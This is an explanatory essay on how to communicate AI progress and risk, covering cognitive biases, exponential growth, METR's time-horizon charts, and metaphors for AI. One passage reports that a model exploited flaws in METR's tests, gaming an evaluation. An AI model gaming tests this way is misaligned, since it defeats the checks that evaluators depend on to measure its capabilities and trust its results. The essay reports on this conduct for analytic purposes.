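Teaching people that AI can never have goals would still be wrong, since researchers disagree about whether it can. People should ask for evidence of what a system has done in tests, and treat its angry or affectionate words as weak evidence of its motives.

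Public debates can also exaggerate danger because of who joins them. Suppose 1,000 people read an argument that AI will destroy humanity, and the 20 who find it most convincing join a campaign. All 20 may be honest and careful, but their agreement doesn't show that the argument is good, because people who found it weak didn't join.

Trippenbach and colleagues say that members of the AI safety community respond unusually to warnings of death. People whose job is to look for danger may also lean towards alarm. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher, 2008) suggests, based on research on biases, that analysts who give early warning of conflicts tend to overestimate the risk.

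AI companies attract a different group, since people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build are unlikely to apply for jobs building it. Those who stay also have motives for not worrying. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who said it was hard to accept that his life's work might be very dangerous. People should ask how a group's members came to join before treating agreement among them as evidence.

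### Whether reminders of death make people reject a warning

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that talk of extinction fails partly because people avoid thinking about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that people defend against this anxiety by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values. They conclude that most people will probably dismiss messages like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", and that many may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk.

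In a typical experiment, researchers ask some people to think about their own death and others to think about something else, then compare how strongly the two groups defend their country or its values. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tested 2,220 participants to try to reproduce a well-known 1994 result. They failed, with or without help from the original authors. The published version reported an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the data were compatible with no effect.

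A reanalysis, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), treats the results as evidence against the theory's prediction. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the US.

Many older studies did find an effect, and some psychologists still trust it because they have found it repeatedly in their own laboratories. In *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues combined 64 results on how death reminders interact with social norms and found a small-to-medium effect of 0.34. But they also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, or that researchers had chosen analyses that produced them.

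A larger review by Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), *Managing the terror of publication bias*, covered between 643 and 825 studies. A critical Replication Index blog post about the review, *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), suggested that it might be the "nail in the coffin" for terror management theory.

Part of the theory has held up better. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, tested 3,447 people in 11 countries and confirmed that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind, especially straight afterwards. So an extinction message may well make people think about death. But the theory explains why such messages fail only if those thoughts also make people defensive, and the large replication found little sign of that. Defensive people would then have to reject the message, which they might not do. Someone who responds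 by holding more tightly to their values might support the campaign if those values include protecting children.

One of Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also counts against the theory. They praise *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, for mobilising the public, and say viewers could relate to it because many remembered the Second World War. Those memories may explain why the danger felt real to viewers, but not why a film full of death didn't drive them away.

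Extinction messages may still be ineffective for other reasons. They performed worst in Seismic's message test, and Rethink Priorities found that people who disagreed with the 2023 statement most often said that other problems mattered more. Campaigners can accept both findings without assuming that people are too afraid of death to listen.

### Using biases against opponents

Teaching people about biases gives them an easy way to dismiss anyone who disagrees. PauseAI, for example, attributes disbelief in human extinction from AI to denial, discomfort with conflicting beliefs and a wish for happy endings. It also claims that people call AI safety a cult or a corporate conspiracy mainly because these explanations are comforting.

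The page offers some real counterarguments, such as that many of the scientists giving warnings have nothing to gain. These would be just as strong without the psychological explanations. An opponent could reply that campaigners have watched too many films and enjoy a dramatic story. Both diagnoses sound plausible, but neither is evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

Knowing more can even make people more biased. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They put more effort into attacking arguments they disagreed with than ones they supported, and politically knowledgeable students did this more. He warns that someone who learns about a new bias may only gain another accusation to make.

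Yudkowsky's answer is to deal with factual errors first. If an opponent has made no factual error, their psychology doesn't matter. He also thinks some accusations are harder to abuse than others. A person who accuses someone of the conjunction fallacy naturally lists the details that make the story less likely, and the other side can then dispute each one. But someone who is told "you're in denial" has nothing to dispute, and any protest can look like more denial.

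This is a good reason to teach people to identify a faulty step in an argument, using examples from both sides, and to avoid guessing at anyone's motives. Teaching this way doesn't fully answer the objection, because a teacher can't control how people use the lesson later.

### Whether training works

Warning people about a bias often does nothing to reduce it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real court case about a flood, that asked people whether a city should have hired someone to watch a drawbridge. Of those who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those who were told that a flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent. A third group was also told about the flood but was instructed to avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to think past events were more predictable than they were, and 56% still called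 the city negligent. Davies and Roy-Stang report similar failures for warnings about anchoring and about following the crowd in financial decisions.

Explaining a bias sometimes helps people avoid it. Davies and Roy-Stang cite a study in which operations managers who learned a definition and an example made fewer errors from judging by resemblance, the kind of thinking behind the Linda mistake. This is a partial exception to Astral Codex Ten's view that such explanations don't help.

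Practice with feedback can help too. In one study, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true answers, then saw how often they had been wrong and received a long explanation of overconfidence. The share of true answers outside their ranges fell from 34% before the training to 19% afterwards. At 98% confidence, it should have been 2%.

Other remedies give people something specific to do. To resist an anchor, they can list reasons why the number is irrelevant to the question. To avoid hindsight bias, they can write down their predictions and reasons in advance and reread them later. Someone who makes a forecast about AI can do this without special training.

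Improvement on one task doesn't prove that people reason better in general. Someone who learns to give wider ranges for egg production may be as overconfident as before about when AI will replace accountants. To find out, a teacher would need to test them on new questions about AI, such as forecasts that can be checked within a few months.

Sometimes people can avoid a mistake without learning about the bias. In the replication of the Linda experiment, the error rate fell from 58% to 33% when participants had a small incentive to answer correctly. According to Davies and Roy-Stang, it was 34% when they could consult one other person and 17.2% when they could consult two. This was one study of one puzzle, but a school or community group could easily try having people discuss a question about AI in threes before they answer.

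## Explaining fast growth in AI capability

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor, such as savings that earn compound interest. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes forecasts of very rapid AI progress, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss. Their claim is plausible, but they infer it from earlier experiments on other kinds of growth.

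### How people misjudge doubling

Wagenaar and Sagaria studied the bias in 1975, using rising pollution as an example, and proposed a formula for it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) restates the formula. If a quantity starts at *κ* and grows at a rate *ρ*, its true size after time *t* is *κ*(1 + *ρ*)^*t*. People answer as if it were *ακ*(1 + *ρ*)^(*βt*), where *β* is between 0 and 1 and *α* is at least 1. When *β* is below 1, people judge as if less time had passed, and when *α* is above 1, they partly make up for this by starting from a higher number.

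The size of the error depends heavily on how the question is asked. During Switzerland's first coronavirus lockdown in March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 459 university students about a country with 974 cases of a disease (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). They told some students that cases grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some had to estimate the number of cases after 30 days, and others how long the country would take to reach a million. The students were not supposed to use calculators.

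| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | How many cases? | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | How many cases? | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | How long? | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | How long? | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

With *α* set to 1, the median answer of 15,000 is the number of cases the country would have after 12 days instead of 30. Students who heard the doubling time still fell far short, but by much less, answering as if 24 days had passed.

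The last column counts only guesses that were too low. When the disease doubled every eight days, the median student who heard the doubling time guessed 15,000 cases, slightly above the true 13,000, and only 41% of those students guessed too low. A communicator who wants accuracy also has to count the people who guess too high.

Students were especially bad at judging the benefit of slowing the disease. Slowing its growth from 26% to 9% a day would have prevented about 985,000 cases in a month, but the median guess was 8,600. When growth was described in doubling times, the median guess rose only to 82,000. People who accept that AI is improving quickly may likewise underestimate how much difference slower progress would make, whether they favour slowing AI or oppose it.

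Knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it. Most students who estimated case numbers guessed too low, whether they were given growth rates or doubling times, even though 83% of the first group and 91% of the second thought that most other participants had guessed too low.

### Corrections that helped

A short explanation can reduce people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run with Americans in March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They put the early figures too high and the late ones too low, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

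In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates were closer to the real curve but still too low.

The third study tested a different method, estimating in steps. All participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. One group estimated only the final figure. The other first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and its final figures were 173% higher on average (2.7 times as high). Both groups had the same absolute numbers, so the intermediate estimates caused the difference.

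In both experiments, people who received the correction also supported social distancing more. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, found that a simple explanation also reduced the bias among German students that November and raised their approval of contact restrictions. But Schonger and Sele note that teaching people about exponential growth has had almost no effect in some other studies. Lammers and colleagues suspect that their participants learned more readily because the epidemic threatened them personally and filled the news. People who don't feel threatened by AI may be slower to learn.

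Lammers and colleagues could treat support for social distancing as a good result because slowing the coronavirus was the best defence available. No AI policy is clearly the best one available, so a lesson on doubling succeeds if it improves people's estimates, even if their opinion of AI doesn't change.

### An example with AI

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose the horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. A teacher using the step method could ask people to write down each value in turn: 2 hours after four months, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 64 hours after two years. Someone who instead adds an hour every four months gets 4 hours after one year and 7 after two.

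In general, a horizon that starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months reaches *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. The formula makes it easy to try other doubling times:

| Doubling time | Horizon after two years | Time until it reaches a 40-hour working week |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 11 hours | 37 months |
| 4 months | 64 hours | 21 months |
| 89 days | nearly 300 hours | 16 months |

The person who added instead of doubling was wrong by a factor of nine. Two people who both do the arithmetic correctly, one using a doubling time of seven months and the other 89 days, get answers that differ by a factor of 27. Anyone who corrects the bias but picks the fastest trend without saying so replaces one error with another that may be larger.

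All these doubling times have some support. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, first reported a doubling time of about seven months, using models released since 2019. It said progress might have sped up in 2024, but the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that only six data points supported this. When METR revised its tests in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. The post draws three lines through much the same history: the old trend, a faster one of about 3.5 months, and a fast one that slows again by the end of 2026. A communicator should show at least two such lines and say which years of data each is based on.

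The last column of the table may be the better one to show people. It frames growth as a question of how long, the form of question that Schonger and Sele's students handled best. It also makes the disagreement easier to grasp, since the disagreement becomes whether a week-long task is 16 months or three years away.

### METR's chart as a public model

METR's chart plots the time horizons of leading AI models against their release dates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gets each point. First, METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has the AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

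chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly 50%, which is the success rate METR usually quotes. If *k* were 1, the AI would need tasks only a quarter as long to succeed 80% of the time.

The chart works well as a public model because everyone knows what an hour's work is, whereas most test scores mean nothing to a layperson. But the familiar unit is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for a person, though many people take it to mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person would. An AI with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly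 that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

An AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day of anyone's job, and assuming that it can is the most consequential mistake. METR compares its figures to the work of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee would often be much faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, unlike most jobs. METR expects horizons to differ enormously in other kinds of work, although it has found similar growth rates in several of them.

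The individual points are uncertain too. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, highlights one with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That is three and a half doublings, or 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, said that the exponential trend appears whichever reasonable curve one fits to the success rates. This addresses a complaint about the method but doesn't narrow the range.

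By 2026 the test was barely hard enough to measure the best models. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in May it still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also made the results harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up, so the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

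METR has since widened its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one that involved judging conceptual arguments. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. But models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

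### The same progress in ordinary work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published as that update came out, the technology writer Ramez Naam forcefully criticized the chart as a guide to real work. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own researchers' use of AI. He found that, at an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

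Part of the gap arises because the AI is being compared with different people. Naam says METR knew that a specialist might need only a tenth of the time its testers took, but even that difference would leave the estimates three to four times too long. Naam also claims more in his title than in his text, where he accepts that the charts may correctly describe performance on the tests.

The choice of success rate also changes the impression. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. A campaigner could say that these agents do nearly half of such tasks, while a sceptic could say that the same agents are dependable only on tasks of up to 16 minutes. The average also hides large differences between types of task. Agents succeeded 79% of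 the time at monitoring the training of a model but only 25% at writing code to run one for users.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening" has reached far more people than METR's chart. Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, posted it on X in February 2026. It had 20 million views within a day and 65 million after two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. The Wikipedia article on the essay later put the total at more than 80 million, though a view doesn't mean that someone read all 5,000 words.

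*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) begins by asking readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas and most thought them odd. In the shortened version that *Fortune* published, Shumer says that AI is at the same stage and will be "much, much bigger than Covid". He describes telling an AI what software he wants, leaving for four hours and returning to finished work. He expects lawyers, accountants and other office workers to have the same experience within one to five years, and advises them to practise for an hour a day with the best paid-for models.

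The comparison has some merit because most readers remember how quickly a small number of cases led to a lockdown. Lammers and colleagues also cite research in which people who had lived through Israel's hyperinflation of the early 1980s learned more easily to correct the bias. But epidemiologists can count cases and measure their doubling time, while Shumer's shortened essay includes no such figures for AI, so readers get a sense of speed that they cannot check. February 2020 is also an example of a warning that came true, and readers would have drawn a different lesson from one of the many that did not.

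Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, makes the most useful objection, which is that a virus spreads whether or not institutions are ready, while AI adoption depends on markets, regulations, purchasing decisions and liability rules. He adds that nearly all of Shumer's evidence is personal. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, agree that AI can complete long, complex tasks very quickly, but call Shumer's tone and conclusions irresponsible. Shumer partly anticipates Pavón's objection by saying that regulation and liability will slow adoption in some industries, but his opening comparison to a virus gives the opposite impression.

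One of his claims, that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, readers can be "almost certain that in six months it'll do it near perfectly", is specific enough to test. OpenAI's agents kind of worked on two-to-four-hour research tasks in March. Seven months later their success rate had doubled, but they still failed more than half the time. The progress was remarkable, but the prediction was wrong as a general rule. It may have been more accurate elsewhere, since these tasks are harder than most office work.

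### When growth might slow

The main objection to any exponential forecast is that growth never continues forever. Many things follow an S-curve, in which they grow slowly, then quickly, then level off near a ceiling. The early part of this curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. The table shows how a one-hour horizon that at first doubles about every four months would grow under three different ceilings.

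| Time passed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 339 hours | 84 hours |

After a year, no test as imprecise as METR's could tell these futures apart. After three years they are completely different.

Lammers and colleagues told participants that US coronavirus cases were doubling every three days and would keep doing so. This corrected a real error about the previous week, but it would have produced an absurd forecast for the following month. The country had about 200,000 cases at the end of March 2020, so at that rate every American would have had the virus by early May.

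METR says it does not fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. When data cover only the early part of a curve, tiny changes in them also produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it does not show that the ceiling is far away. It is an equally good reason to doubt a sceptic who is sure that progress is about to level off.

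Better evidence would come from studying what is driving the growth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its conclusions after several weeks inside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but said it was not confident about this. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

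Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If spending is the main cause, progress should slow when investors stop increasing it. If instead AI is doing more and more of the research, growth could continue for longer or even speed up, until something else runs short.

A ceiling on the length of tasks AI systems can complete would not necessarily be comforting. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, they could still complete tasks that take a person about six months of full-time work, and whether that is dangerous would depend on the tasks.

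A fair explanation can fit all this into a few sentences: "On self-contained programming tasks, the length of job that leading AI systems finish about half the time has been doubling every three to seven months. If that continues, they could go from two-day jobs to month-long ones in ten months to two years. Growth like this always slows eventually, but nobody knows when. In everyday work, AI is much less reliable than these tests suggest." Anyone who uses the S-curve to reassure the public should be equally specific, stating the level at which they expect progress to flatten and their evidence for it.

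## Choosing and checking a metaphor

Doubling times can show people how fast AI is improving, but not why engineers struggle to predict what a new model will do or why a hospital may take years to adopt it. To explain these, communicators usually compare AI with something familiar. A good comparison is quick to say and easy to repeat, but the speaker can't fully control what listeners take from it.

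### How people draw conclusions from a comparison

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an explanation of this in *Structure‐Mapping* (1983). When people understand a comparison, they match the relations between things and mostly ignore the things' own attributes. For example, teachers often compare an electric current to water flowing through a pipe. Students carry over the relation between pressure and flow. More pressure pushes more water through a pipe, so a higher voltage should push more current through a wire. They don't conclude that electricity is wet, because wetness is an attribute of water, not a relation.

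People then go beyond what the teacher said. If part of the familiar case has no counterpart yet in the new one, they supply one, as Gentner (2025) describes in *Analogy*. A student who knows that water pours out of a cut pipe may expect electricity to pour out of a cut wire, when in fact the current stops. The teacher never mentioned leaks and may not find out that the student expects them.

In a comparison, people prefer connected systems of relations, such as a chain of causes, to isolated similarities. This helps explain why comparisons that come with a story are appealing. Someone who hears that AI is like a genie gets a sequence of events, from the careless wish to the disaster.

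Most people don't find useful comparisons on their own. Gentner describes a study in which participants had to write a persuasive comparison for a situation that matched the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. This may be why AI reminds some people of robots in films but few people of a new medicine, which regulators test because nobody can predict all its side effects. A communicator can help by supplying a comparison that people wouldn't have thought of.

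### From comparisons to laws

Comparisons can also affect what happens to a technology. In *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas describes five stages at which this occurs.

Metaphors can influence a technology as early as its invention. Engineers who thought of an electric car as a "computer on wheels" kept working on the idea after General Motors cancelled its own model. In the Soviet Union, Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between humans and machines, so researchers treated computers as tools to think with. The Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

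Comparisons also influence which researchers study a technology's effects, and which of those effects politicians notice. Campaigners against landmines and blinding lasers succeeded partly by describing the injuries vividly, but the same approach has helped the campaign against "killer robots" less. Officials writing policy then choose tools that fit the comparison they have in mind. If they think of AI as a product, they turn to product safety law, which may not cover risks that arise while a company is developing a system.

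Finally, courts have to decide which existing law applies. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Others replied that the systems don't store copies and are more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A judge who accepts the first comparison is more likely to find that the companies broke copyright law.

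Most of this evidence is historical, so it can't show what would have happened if people had used different words. Engineers might have stayed with electric cars anyway. The court case is more convincing because lawyers have to argue that a new thing resembles something the law already covers.

Readers can draw false conclusions from a metaphor, so a communicator who wants them to have accurate beliefs needs a stricter rule than whether the metaphor suits its purpose. Maas thinks a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, which is a reasonable rule for comparing legal strategies.

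### A procedure for checking

Maas suggests asking which features of AI a metaphor emphasises, which it leaves out and what other metaphors were available. Gentner gives tests for the conclusions people draw: the matches have to be consistent, the conclusions must not contradict known facts about the new case, and they should be relevant to the purpose. A communicator can combine these ideas in five steps:

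1. Write down the one relation you want to teach, in plain words and without the metaphor.
2. List what else carries over correctly.
3. List the false conclusions that readers are likely to draw, including those that would help your own side.
4. Find where the comparison breaks, and decide whether readers need to know.
5. Ask some readers what they infer.

Writers tend to skip the last step because they already know what they meant, but it can take little effort. Before an experiment on metaphors for crime, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011, *Metaphors We Think With*) asked 28 people to imagine either a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on it, and to say what the city should do. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it.

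Before comparing AI to a new species, a communicator could ask people what they would do if a real one appeared. If most people say "hunt it" or "put it in a reserve", the metaphor will suggest answers that make no sense for software.

### "AI is grown, not built"

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has often said that AI systems are grown more than built. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison in their 2025 book and use it to argue that humans could not control a superintelligence.

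The metaphor should show that engineers train a model's behaviour rather than write it. A gardener chooses the seed, the soil and the amount of water, but doesn't decide where each leaf goes. Likewise, engineers choose the examples, the training method and the amount of computing power. Software then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, until its output improves. Nobody picks those numbers by hand or can read them like a computer program.

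Several other conclusions about growing plants also hold for AI. Engineers, like growers, can be surprised by the result. A gardener who dislikes a plant's shape has to prune it or change how it grows, rather than correct an instruction inside it. Similarly, engineers usually deal with unwanted behavior in a model by training it further or adding controls around it. In both cases, the process doesn't guarantee the result, so someone has to inspect it.

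Readers may also conclude that:

- AI is alive, or wants to survive.
- A chatbot keeps growing by itself after its release. In fact companies usually fix a model's internal numbers before releasing it, and later replace it with a new version.
- AI will stop growing at some natural adult size. It may reach a limit, but plants tell us nothing about where.
- Nobody is to blame for what it does, as nobody is to blame for a weed.

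The last of these would suit AI companies. Maas similarly worries that calling AI a "black box" can draw attention away from the human decisions behind a system. Campaigners who say "grown" to make AI sound uncontrollable may therefore weaken their own case for holding companies responsible.

Comparing an AI model to a grown plant is inaccurate in at least three ways. First, engineers do build many parts of an AI system, including the training software, the data filters and the product around the model. Second, they can copy a finished model exactly and run thousands of tests on the copies, which no gardener can do with a plant. Third, a plant competes for light because doing so helped its ancestors survive, and a model has no such ancestry. If an AI system acquires goals of its own, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it must do so in some other way. The word "grown" supports the claim that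 engineers may get behaviour they didn't choose, but it gives no reason to expect that behaviour to be hostile.

A safer version might be: "Engineers grow a chatbot's behaviour by training it on examples, so they can't be sure what they will get. But they choose the examples and tests, and decide whether to release the chatbot."

To check this version, a writer could ask readers whether the chatbot on their phone changes itself overnight, and who is responsible if it gives dangerous advice. Readers should answer that it doesn't, and that the company is at least partly responsible. If many get these questions wrong, the writer should change the wording or drop the metaphor.

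### "AI is a normal technology, like electricity"

People with opposite expectations of AI compare it to electricity. The AI researcher Andrew Ng popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity" to say that AI would transform every industry. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as an example of how slowly such transformations happen. Someone who hears only "AI is like electricity" can't tell which point the speaker is making, so the speaker needs to say plainly how the two are alike.

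Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity to argue that a technology useful for almost everything changes the economy only after people have reorganised their work around it. Factory owners gained little when they just replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its old procedures may be making the same mistake.

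The comparison with electricity is also useful for thinking about safety. People made electricity safe by introducing fuses, wiring rules and inspections where it was used, often after accidents, rather than by deciding once and for all whether to allow it. Maas adds that the comparison draws attention to how a technology's benefits are distributed, since a widely used technology can increase inequality.

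The false conclusions people are likely to draw from comparing AI to electricity are mostly reassuring. One is that AI must take as many decades to spread as electricity did. Electricity needed power stations and new wiring in every building, whereas people can use a chatbot on a phone they already own. About half of American adults were using chatbots just over three years after ChatGPT appeared. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because using a chatbot is not the same as reorganising a hospital, but it shows that one of the delays that slowed electricity has gone.

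Comparing AI to electricity may also suggest that AI only does what someone switches it on to do. Electric current doesn't carry out instructions, but an AI agent does, and it can take many steps that its user never specified. Readers may also think that experts understand AI as well as they understand electricity. An engineer can calculate what a circuit will do before building it, but nobody can do this for a large AI model. The word "normal" may suggest that little will change, although electricity changed almost every part of daily life.

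How well the comparison with electricity works depends on who is using AI. It works well for hospitals and banks, which have to follow rules and answer for mistakes, but badly for criminals, who can try a new model the day it comes out without anyone's approval. It may work worst inside AI companies. Better electricity supplies did little to help people invent even better ones, but METR thinks AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Faster research wouldn't remove the delays in hospitals, but some dangers can arise before slow institutions adopt AI.

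A fairer version would keep the comparison but also say where it fails: "Like electricity, AI may take decades to change most workplaces, because people have to redesign the work. Unlike electricity, it can act on instructions, and some people can use a new version immediately." To test this version, a writer could ask readers how soon they expect AI to change a hospital and how soon fraudsters could use it. Readers who give the same answer to both have missed the difference described in the second sentence.

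### Five other metaphors

The table applies the middle steps of the procedure to five more comparisons.

| Metaphor and source | What it teaches correctly | A likely false conclusion | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gorillas, or a second species.** Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* describes the "gorilla problem"; Richard Ngo wrote of a "second species" in 2020 | A less capable group can come to depend on a more capable one, even if nobody hates it | AI will want territory or dominance, as animals do | Gorillas didn't design humans, test them or decide whether to create them |
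| **The genie, or King Midas.** Both are old tales; the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied stories about wishes to machines in the 1960s, and Russell uses Midas | A system can do what you asked for and not what you wanted | AI twists people's words out of spite, or careful wording would solve the problem | Chatbots often interpret vague requests sensibly, and users can usually correct them and try again |
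| **Nuclear weapons.** No single source; the 2023 statement on extinction named AI alongside nuclear war | Countries may race to build something that endangers them all | AI is only a weapon, and governments already control it | AI has countless peaceful uses, private companies lead its development, and people can copy software cheaply |
| **The stochastic parrot.** Bender and colleagues, 2021 | A system can produce fluent text from patterns in other people's writing | AI can't solve a new problem or do serious harm | Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, and connect them to tools that act on other systems |
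| **"A country of geniuses in a datacenter."** Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | Many copies of a capable system could work on problems at once | Their discoveries would reach the public almost immediately | Copies may all make the same mistake, and new drugs still need trials on people |

People on every side can find a metaphor here that suits them, and because each metaphor contains something true, a bad use of one is easy to defend. If a critic objects that "second species" makes AI sound like an animal, the speaker can reply with the true point about dependence. But the speaker is still responsible for the impression the metaphor left on most listeners.

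Using two metaphors together may help. Gentner reports that comparing two cases makes their common structure easier to notice and remember, especially if that structure has a name. For example, gorillas and King Midas have little in common on the surface, but both can illustrate harm without malice. Humans have destroyed gorillas' habitat without hating gorillas, and Midas's wish ruined him although nobody was trying to trick him. A reader who compares the two may remember the shared idea even after forgetting the details of each story. This approach should be tested on readers before anyone assumes it works for AI.

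It is also easier to explain where a comparison fails once readers have understood it. Gentner notes that when people have lined up two cases, differences between matching parts stand out. "Gorillas never got to test us first" makes sense immediately to someone who has already matched gorillas with humans and humans with AI. Readers can also see from it that people still have the chance to test AI.

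### Whether a metaphor changes opinions

In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's best-known experiment, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. The students were then asked how to reduce crime. In the beast group, 74% suggested tougher enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences. Only 56% of the virus group did so, and the rest of that group preferred social reforms such as better education.

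A second experiment, run online, changed only one word, calling crime either "a beast" or "a virus". The shares were 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus". The word made no difference when people saw it on its own before reading a report without the metaphor. In another version, people chose which subject to investigate further, and 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. The metaphor did not have this effect when it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use an early metaphor to interpret whatever they read next.

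Most readers didn't notice the metaphor's influence. In the first experiment, only 3% said the metaphor had affected them most, while most pointed to the statistics. A later study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

But these experiments lacked a group that read no metaphor, so they couldn't show how the report alone would have affected readers. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added such a group by telling some readers that "crime is a problem". They also wrote a version of the report without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could support either metaphor. In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's views before and after reading.

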